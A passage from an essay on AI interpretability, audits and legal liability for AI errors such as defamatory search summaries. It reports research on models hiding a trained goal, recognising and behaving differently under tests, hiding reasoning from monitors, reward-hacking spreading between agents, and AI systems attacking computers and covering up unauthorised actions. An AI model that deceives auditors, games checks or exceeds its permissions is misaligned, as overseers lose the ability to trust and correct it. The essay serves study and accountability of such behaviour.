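AxBench is a strong argument against using a sparse autoencoder when a sentence in the prompt would work. But a developer has to know what is wrong before writing that sentence, and AxBench didn't test how well the tools help developers find out.

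*Features as Rewards*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, gives the clearest numbers for a repair based on a model's internals. Goodfire's researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to detect when the model was probably making something up. They then used the classifier's scores as rewards in further training, so that the model learned to correct doubtful claims. They reported that the resulting model was 58 percent less likely to hallucinate and did about as well as before on standard tests. Because they had used the classifier in training, they would need a separate test to show how much the model had really improved.

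That repair also needed only a fairly reliable sign inside the model that it was making something up, not an attribution graph or an explanation of any particular error. Companies have published much less about such repairs to the commercial models most people use.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Looking inside a model would help confirm that a correction worked if it revealed faults that ordinary tests miss. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

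In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a version of Claude that it had trained to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and didn't find it. According to Anthropic, interpretability methods revealed features connected with the hidden goal. However, successful teams also searched the training data, so we can't tell from this result how much the features contributed. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate.

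Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times. A single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

We can calculate how much a clean result from such an audit is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a flaw of this kind, and that the audit finds such flaws 42 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw falls to

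(0.2 × 0.58) / (0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8) ≈ 13 percent.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that a model has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw. If an audit that finds 90 percent of such flaws finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2 percent. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, but the calculation shows why developers should measure how often an audit finds flaws before they rely on it to clear a model.

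A newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Agents with this tool did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is an important improvement because outside auditors will often not have that data.

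The descriptions can be wrong, though. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that they contain false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that training at first improved every auditing skill they measured, but longer training could make some worse.

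These problems probably come largely from the score used in training. It rewards a description if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, even if the description is false or doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Chen's alternative has the second copy estimate the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing's extensions of the method also reduced the number of false claims. Still, an investigator should treat a description as a lead to check by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

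Access to a model's internals may also matter less than the three teams' success suggests. In 2026, researchers released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, and used it to compare many tools on the same task. Their agents did best with tools that questioned the model in many different ways without looking inside it.

### Internal evidence before a release

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests before its release in 2025. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0 to about 8 percent, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

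This is probably the best example of internal evidence correcting a misleading test. The 8 percent showed that the score of zero was unreliable, but it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves with real users, because subtracting the vector only partly removed the recognition and may have changed other things. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of activations to find further cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and checked these findings with independent methods.

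Internal evidence can also show that a repair has failed. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and individual neurons helped show how. An ordinary test would have shown only that the models gave worse answers. Researchers have had less success using internal evidence to show that knowledge is completely gone, because when they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place.

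Companies have more reason to look inside their models now than they did in 2025. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write out less of their reasoning, people who read only the text will miss more of it.

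Another reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now helps investigate such incidents and explain them to the public. Microsoft never gave Bernklau that part of accountability. An investigation by the company responsible is still weaker than an independent one, especially if outsiders can't examine the same activations.

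### How legible are neural networks?

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that researchers had been wrong to abandon individual neurons. He had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

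Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had unrelated jobs, although each developed from the one before. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90 percent of these have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model were interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

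Other research supports parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already found that tracing a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the main neuron blocks of another Qwen model raised that model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

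Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's function. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. However, the comparison passages were random text, and it isn't very hard to tell a passage that activates a "Colorado" neuron from a random one. A harder test would use passages about neighbouring states.

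Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It reads what they add with the *J-lens*, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

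One of their examples shows why readable neurons don't solve the confinement problem. A neuron in Llama 3.1 adds "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's function is easy to describe, but a developer who switched it off to change what the model writes about the software could also affect the model's answers about the Bible.

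According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts, a computer scientist at Stanford, told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could describe most of a model's neurons correctly and still be unable to explain how thousands of them combine to produce an argument or a lie.

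That combination may become harder to follow as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error each time. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token was about 20 times higher. The 2.9 percent rise is also an average over all kinds of text, so switching off weak neurons might do little harm to common sentences and much more to rare facts, such as what a local journalist does for a living.

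Outsiders also cannot tell how well the results apply to the leading commercial models, because the companies keep the designs secret. The blogger testingthewaters makes this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), but says at least some of the work should transfer. Cammarata says he found similar results in open models with trillions of weights, so size alone may not be the obstacle.

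Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raise a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that it may be impossible to compress their workings into an explanation a person could follow. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity, as steering does, before individual components. The later neuron results don't refute this objection, because Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that understanding the components would be enough to understand the whole.

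Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, component by component. Over the past year it has shifted to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey mostly cites the urgency of present problems and doesn't concede that full understanding is impossible. But one of the best-equipped teams in the field no longer treats full understanding as its main goal, only weeks after Cammarata's essay made it look closer.

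### How much understanding a repair needs

Critics such as Boiten want engineers to understand the parts of a system well enough to know what the whole will do. No published method makes this possible for a large language model. An attribution graph covers only one prompt and doesn't explain the computation represented by its error terms. Labelling every neuron would still not explain how the neurons interact.

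A repair requires much less, because the developer only has to know of something they can change and have some evidence that changing it affects the error. The trace of the Karpathy answer meets this standard, although it explains only part of the mechanism. Goodfire's hallucination classifier also meets it, while explaining even less.

A partial explanation can also help a developer choose which repair to try. If Copilot called Bernklau a criminal because it misread one of his articles in the search results, Microsoft should have changed how the software presents search results to the model. If the model made the accusation without help from search, a note about him or further training would have made more sense. An internal investigation might have identified the cause within days, without anyone understanding the rest of the model.

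But the same investigation could not have shown that Copilot would never accuse another court reporter. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and an error may also arise through several. Blocking the path an engineer has found leaves any others open, so the engineer still has to test the repaired system on other reporters, judges and witnesses.

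## How the law assigns liability without a culprit

A company may never find out why its system accused someone, but a court can still order it to pay. Long before AI, courts dealt with harms that had no obvious culprit, such as injuries from exploding boilers and contaminated food, and they have several rules for such cases.

Suppose someone searches for Ashdown Roofing, an invented firm with six employees, and reads in the search engine's AI summary that Ashdown takes deposits and never does the work. The system has confused Ashdown with a fraudulent company with a similar name. A comparison website copies the summary. Customers cancel, and Ashdown loses £200,000 of work and closes. The search company had licensed the model from a separate developer, and nobody at the three companies meant to harm Ashdown.

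Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, says something similar happened to it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told the firm they had cancelled because they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the firm. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025.

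### Four rules applied to one ruined firm

The details vary between countries, but in outline Ashdown's position would be:

| Rule | What Ashdown must prove | Who pays | Who can recover from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company owed it reasonable care, fell short, and so caused the loss | The careless company | Careless companies from each other |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wrongfully caused the loss while doing their job | The employer | The employer from the employee, though this is rare |
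| Strict product liability | A defect in a product caused a kind of loss that the rule covers | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller | The search company from the developer, if the model was defective |
| Joint and several liability | Two or more companies are liable for the same loss | Any of them, up to the full amount | The company that paid from the others, according to their shares |

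The hardest part of a negligence claim is usually showing that someone was careless. American courts sometimes use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that false summaries ruin 60 firms like Ashdown each year, at £200,000 each. Checking every accusation against its sources would cost £2 million a year and save 50 of them, which is worth £10 million. A search company that doesn't check is negligent. But if saving the last ten firms would cost another £5 million, the company can reasonably decline, because their losses come to only £2 million. Those ten firms then get nothing, although the summaries about them were just as false.

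In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that negligence may not be an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Jurors may apply a stricter standard than the negligence formula, though. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

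Many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Ashdown would more likely sue for defamation. In the United States, it would generally still have to show at least negligence. The radio host's case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, failed on this point and two others. The court held that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the output could not have taken it as fact (Tedone, *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, 2026). Walters also admitted that the output had not damaged him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Ashdown would have a much stronger case on damage because it can point to cancelled contracts. But the court also rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model makes up (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit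 Over Hallucination*).

A later American case has got further. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge thought that ordinary defamation precedents were enough at this stage. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Before any evidence had come in, the judge wasn't willing to rule out that a model can understand its own programming. Models often produce convincing but false explanations of their errors, so the chatbot's output would be very weak evidence of deliberate bias. Google's internal records would be much better evidence,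 and the ruling brings Starbuck closer to seeing them.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It would help Ashdown if, say, an employee had read its complaint and ignored it. It helps much less when many people each made a small and reasonable contribution, because Ashdown still has to show that an employee did something wrong. The AI system's error doesn't count, because under current law the system is neither an employee nor a person capable of committing a wrong.

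Under strict liability, Ashdown would not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused its loss, so the ten firms that negligence law leaves out could in principle recover. The search company would then pay £2 million a year for errors it wasn't worth preventing, and would have to consider that cost when deciding whether to summarise accusations at all. But a product is usually defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a company might argue that everyone expects a language model to be wrong sometimes. Product liability also usually excludes purely financial losses, which are the only kind Ashdown has.

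When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any one of them. Suppose a court holds all three companies liable and sets their shares at 60 percent for the search company, 30 percent for the developer and 10 percent for the comparison website. Ashdown can collect the whole £200,000 from the search company, which can then recover £60,000 from the developer and £20,000 from the website. If the website has gone bankrupt, the other two companies bear its £20,000. Without this rule, Ashdown would have to sue each company for its share and would lose the website's £20,000. The problem of many hands remains, but the companies have to resolve it among themselves after the victim has been paid.

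### The Munich ruling against Google

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I held Google directly responsible for its AI search summaries. The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. According to the court's *Final Judgment* (2026), someone searched in January for the shop's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview began with "Yes" and said that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It linked the shop to subscription traps run by companies unconnected to the publishers. Its main source was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

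The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. Eight days after the letter, a search still produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

German law distinguishes between a *direct interferer*, who infringes someone's rights through its own conduct, and an *indirect interferer*, who only contributes to an infringement by others. Search engines have long counted as indirect interferers, and are liable only if they fail to act after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google argued that this protection covered AI Overviews as well. The court disagreed for several reasons:

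- The overview arranged the material in its own words and under its own headings, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Earlier courts had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can use it perfectly well without AI summaries.
- A search engine can't investigate the claims on millions of other people's websites, but Google can at least compare its own summary with the sources it used.
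- The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no remedy.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared users who don't check the links to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that a summary would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

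Google also produced complaints from customer review sites as evidence, but most were about poor service, not about people being tricked into subscriptions. Because the factual claims were so damaging, Google had to prove them true, and its failure to do so decided the outcome for some of them. The publishers lost on a milder statement, that they worked with a debt collection agency, because they had to prove it false and did not.

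Google's last defence was that the problem had gone away, because its system had revised the summaries and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court accepted that the old text no longer appeared but found that nobody could reliably rule out its return. Boiten argues against using such systems because it is impossible to show that an error is gone, while the Munich court took this as a reason to make Google legally responsible if the error came back.

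The court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages. German law generally allows an injunction without proof of fault but requires at least negligence for damages of this kind. Even a fine for breaking an injunction requires fault, so Google might avoid one if a forbidden statement returned despite every reasonable effort. Because the publishers had complained twice, the court did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains. The ruling is therefore narrower than the headlines suggested, and Ashdown could not rely on it to recover its £200,000.

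Connor reported in June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal. No outlet appears to have reported a decision on an appeal since. Because the case concerns a preliminary injunction, an appeal can go only as far as the higher regional court, not to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a similar ruling from Hamm, based on unfair competition law, in which the judges allowed a further appeal, so the question may still reach the Federal Court of Justice.

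Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI system outputs. He also cites a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabrication and a 2025 decision in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle and dismissed the case because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark dispute over AI summaries that compared branded perfumes with cheap imitations. It held that Google does not control the content of these texts and only creates the technical conditions for them, according to Beckmann's *Generieren von KI-Suchzusammenfassungen stellt keine markenmäßige Benutzung dar* (2026). The Munich and Berlin rulings could both stand because trademark law and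 the law on reputation address different questions, but their descriptions of who controls an AI summary are hard to reconcile.

### Treating an AI agent as its deployer's agent

The Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes more broadly that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for inaccurate summaries its human writers produce, and is bound by contracts a human agent signs in its name. Schneier thinks that letting companies escape these obligations by using AI would give them a perverse reason to replace people, because an AI system would be cheaper than a human writer or doctor and the company would not be liable for its mistakes.

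Schneier cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims case from 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline then refused to give it to him. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. But it treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the case supports Schneier's conclusion more than his reasoning. The dispute was over several hundred dollars, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

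The incentive argument is strong, and it makes one party answerable without anyone having to look inside the model. But calling an AI system an agent doesn't settle what standard it must meet. A doctor who gives bad advice commits malpractice only if the advice falls below what a competent doctor would have given. If a court held AI systems to a similar standard, Ashdown would have to show that a careful human writer would not have confused the two companies. That would be easier than showing what went wrong in the model, and probably easier than proving that someone at the search company was careless. It would still not be strict liability, because careful writers sometimes make mistakes too.

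The principle also helps only if the victim can find the deployer. It would have made Rathbun's operator liable for the agent's conduct, but Scott Shambaugh would still have had to identify the operator. When a small business deploys a chatbot built on a large company's model, the business would pay first, even though it has the least power to improve the model. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer's terms of use may prevent this.

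California has adopted a narrower version of the idea. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument and the one Matthias expected from the manufacturer of his elevator, that the machine had changed itself after it left the factory. But AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. Ashdown would still have to prove its case under existing rules, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. So a company could still argue that nobody could have predicted what its system did, as long as it presents this as evidence that it wasn't careless.

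In autumn 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators pushed for much stronger liability, both civil and criminal, for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse these systems, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. The proposal has not become law. Civil liability without fault has a long history, but serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Criminal liability would therefore either apply only to people who were culpable anyway or punish some who weren't.

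### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU has gone furthest towards liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which were written for physical goods and did not make clear whether they covered software. Which rules apply to an online chatbot may depend on whether a later update changes the system enough to count as a new product.

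The revised directive explicitly classifies software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, which may protect many contributors to a project like OpenClaw. The final product's manufacturer is liable for a defect, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as a model built into someone else's product. If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable. They can't exclude this liability in their terms of use, so a disclaimer like the one Microsoft relied on in Bernklau's case would not work.

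A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Second, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if:

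- the victim would face excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence
- the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is at least likely.

The presumption helps people who were harmed by a language model but can't identify the specific fault. Evidence of similar errors might be enough to raise it, and the company could then try to rebut it by explaining why the same weakness didn't cause the harm. If nobody can explain what happened inside the model, the company bears the consequences.

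The directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it in some circumstances. A company can also argue that a defect didn't exist when the product went on sale, unless the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. Since companies keep control of their chatbots after release, this exception gives them a reason to keep correcting known dangers.

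However, the directive would not help Ashdown Roofing, because only people can claim under it, not companies. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used in business. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, so the firm's owner might have a claim if the accusation made him seriously ill. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own, which leaves out many of the harms that language models most often cause.

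Liability is also harder to establish when the harm comes from wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it was injured. The revised directive also says that information is not a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would presumably argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The victim would reply that the software's function is to produce information. Given the law's purpose, I think the victim has the better argument, but no court has yet decided the question.

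In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's carelessness and its AI system's output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. This might have helped Ashdown, because the directive would have applied to any kind of loss that national law already covered. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims with purely financial losses therefore still depend on national rules, under which they often have to prove carelessness without such presumptions.

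### Objections to liability without fault

One objection is that strict liability punishes people who could not have prevented the harm. The usual reply is that compensation isn't punishment. A court that makes the search company pay one of the ten firms it could not reasonably have protected isn't condemning the company. Someone has to bear the £200,000 loss, and it seems fairer for that to be the company that chose to run the system and profits from it than a roofer who had no say. The company can also spread the cost across millions of users or insure against it.

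This reply works well for Google but less well for a village dentist whose website has a chatbot. The dentist can't improve the model, and a large claim might put the practice out of business. The EU directive can make the developer liable too, which solves part of the problem. But the dentist also needs a practical way to recover money from the developer, and a small business may have little chance of doing so under terms of use it could not negotiate.

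Another objection is that liability will drive useful systems off the market. Schneier thinks the German ruling could be "devastating" for AI Overviews if it stands. He cites tests that found mistakes about 10 percent of the time and calculates that, with more than five trillion searches a year, this means 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors harm nobody, but the number of harmful ones could still be large. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports a similar result, 91 percent accuracy, from an analysis for the New York Times.

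This objection has a serious economic basis, because liability gives a company the right incentive only if the company also receives enough of the benefit. Suppose summaries are worth £100 million a year to users, earn the company £10 million and cause £20 million of harm. Society gains £90 million overall, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose £10 million and switch the summaries off.

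But a company can remove some summaries and keep the rest. If most of the £20 million comes from accusations against named people and firms, it can stop summarising those and keep the recipes and travel advice. Google told Munich Regional Court I that users benefit from the feature, but the court said Google never showed that liability would make AI in search impossible. Schneier would be glad if Google had to improve the system until harmful errors were exceedingly rare, for the sake of people such as Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google after its summary called him a sex offender.

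The objection most relevant to correction is that a company may pay its victims without fixing the system. If repairing a fault costs £5 million and claims come to £1 million a year, paying the claims is cheaper for several years. Some victims will never find out what the system said about them, and others will settle in private, so the claims may be far smaller than the harm. Compensation for Bernklau would not have stopped Copilot from accusing the Tübingen judge.

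Injunctions partly address this problem, since they forbid the company to repeat the statement instead of requiring it to pay damages. But the Munich injunction protects only two publishers, and Google could comply by blocking their names. Disclosure of evidence may help more people. If a court makes a company hand over its test results and complaint records, and these become public, other victims and regulators may learn how common an error is. But a company can usually avoid disclosure by settling early, and no liability rule discussed here requires it to find out why its system failed.

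## Whether a system that cannot be fully inspected can be used responsibly

Liability rules settle who pays after a system has harmed someone. Before that, a hospital, court or employer has to decide whether to use the system at all, knowing that nobody can fully explain how it works. Opponents of these systems argue that no one should use them where errors matter.

### Models that people can read

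The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should rely on models simple enough for people to read. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for:

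- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everybody else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

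A judge who reads this list can see that it leaves out how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. Typing mistakes are also less likely on a short form. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73 percent chance of a mistake, compared with 3 percent for a form with three.

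Rudin is sceptical of the usual alternative, a second model that explains the first. If the second model matched the first perfectly, people could use it instead. If it is right 90 percent of the time, nobody knows which 10 percent of its explanations to distrust. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. That may be true, but a defendant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know how the court's tool actually reached its result.

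Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would make companies report how well readable models do on the same task. Either would put the burden on the seller, which seems right, but neither would rule out language models in general. Her claim that readable models are usually as accurate applies mainly to data such as ages and numbers of offences, and no short list of rules can summarise a search or draft a letter. COMPAS is also an awkward example, because she notes that it isn't a machine learning model and would probably be readable if its owner didn't keep it a trade secret.

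Her argument is much stronger when a company uses a language model for a task that a readable model could do. An employer could have a language model extract each applicant's qualifications and years of experience, then rank the applicants by a published points system. The extracted facts might contain errors, but applicants could check them and add up the points themselves.

### One flaw in every deployment

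In most institutions, an important judgement passes through several people, who may catch each other's mistakes. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, points out that a model merges much of this judgement into one set of weights. Unless something later in the process catches it, a systematic flaw then reaches every deployment at once, which engineers call *common-mode failure*.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of well-qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a well-qualified person who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of being rejected by every one. If all five use the same model and it misjudges the same people each time, the chance is 1 in 5. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but they now fall on the same people, who can't avoid them by applying elsewhere. The real difference is smaller because human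 recruiters share prejudices, so employers' mistakes were never fully independent.

Adding a second AI system as a check helps less than one might hope. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. These agents were teammates working on the same problems, so a separate reviewer might do better, but agents that read each other's work aren't independent checks on each other.

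One advantage of a shared flaw is that a company can fix it for every customer by correcting the model on its own servers. Nobody can retrain all the recruiters in an industry that quickly.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque AI with medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. London concludes that where people understand little about causes, careful tests of results matter more than explanations. He argues that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and he calls a blanket preference for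 simple models "a lethal prejudice".

Joshua Hatherley and two co-authors defend interpretability against this charge. They argue that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could save more lives.

Both sides can cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home might have killed some patients with asthma. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London concludes that people should use a model only for the exact decision on which they have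 tested it. That is good advice, but the team could see the problem in the readable model before anyone was hurt, while a trial might have revealed it only afterwards.

The comparison with medicine also depends on the institutions that make unexplained drugs acceptable. AI has some of these:

- *Trials.* A hospital can use a diagnostic system for some patients and not for others, chosen at random, and compare the results. This suits a tool with one purpose. It suits a chatbot less well, because people use chatbots for almost anything and the company may change the model every few months. Some models also recognise tests, which no tablet does.
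- *Licensing.* A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine. Many countries have a similar process for medical AI, but not for general chatbots. Singhal complains that the developers of the most advanced models choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards. California makes them publish and follow these frameworks but leaves the choices to them.
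- *Recall.* A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day or so, much faster than pharmacies can return a batch of pills. If it has published the weights, it can't recall them at all.
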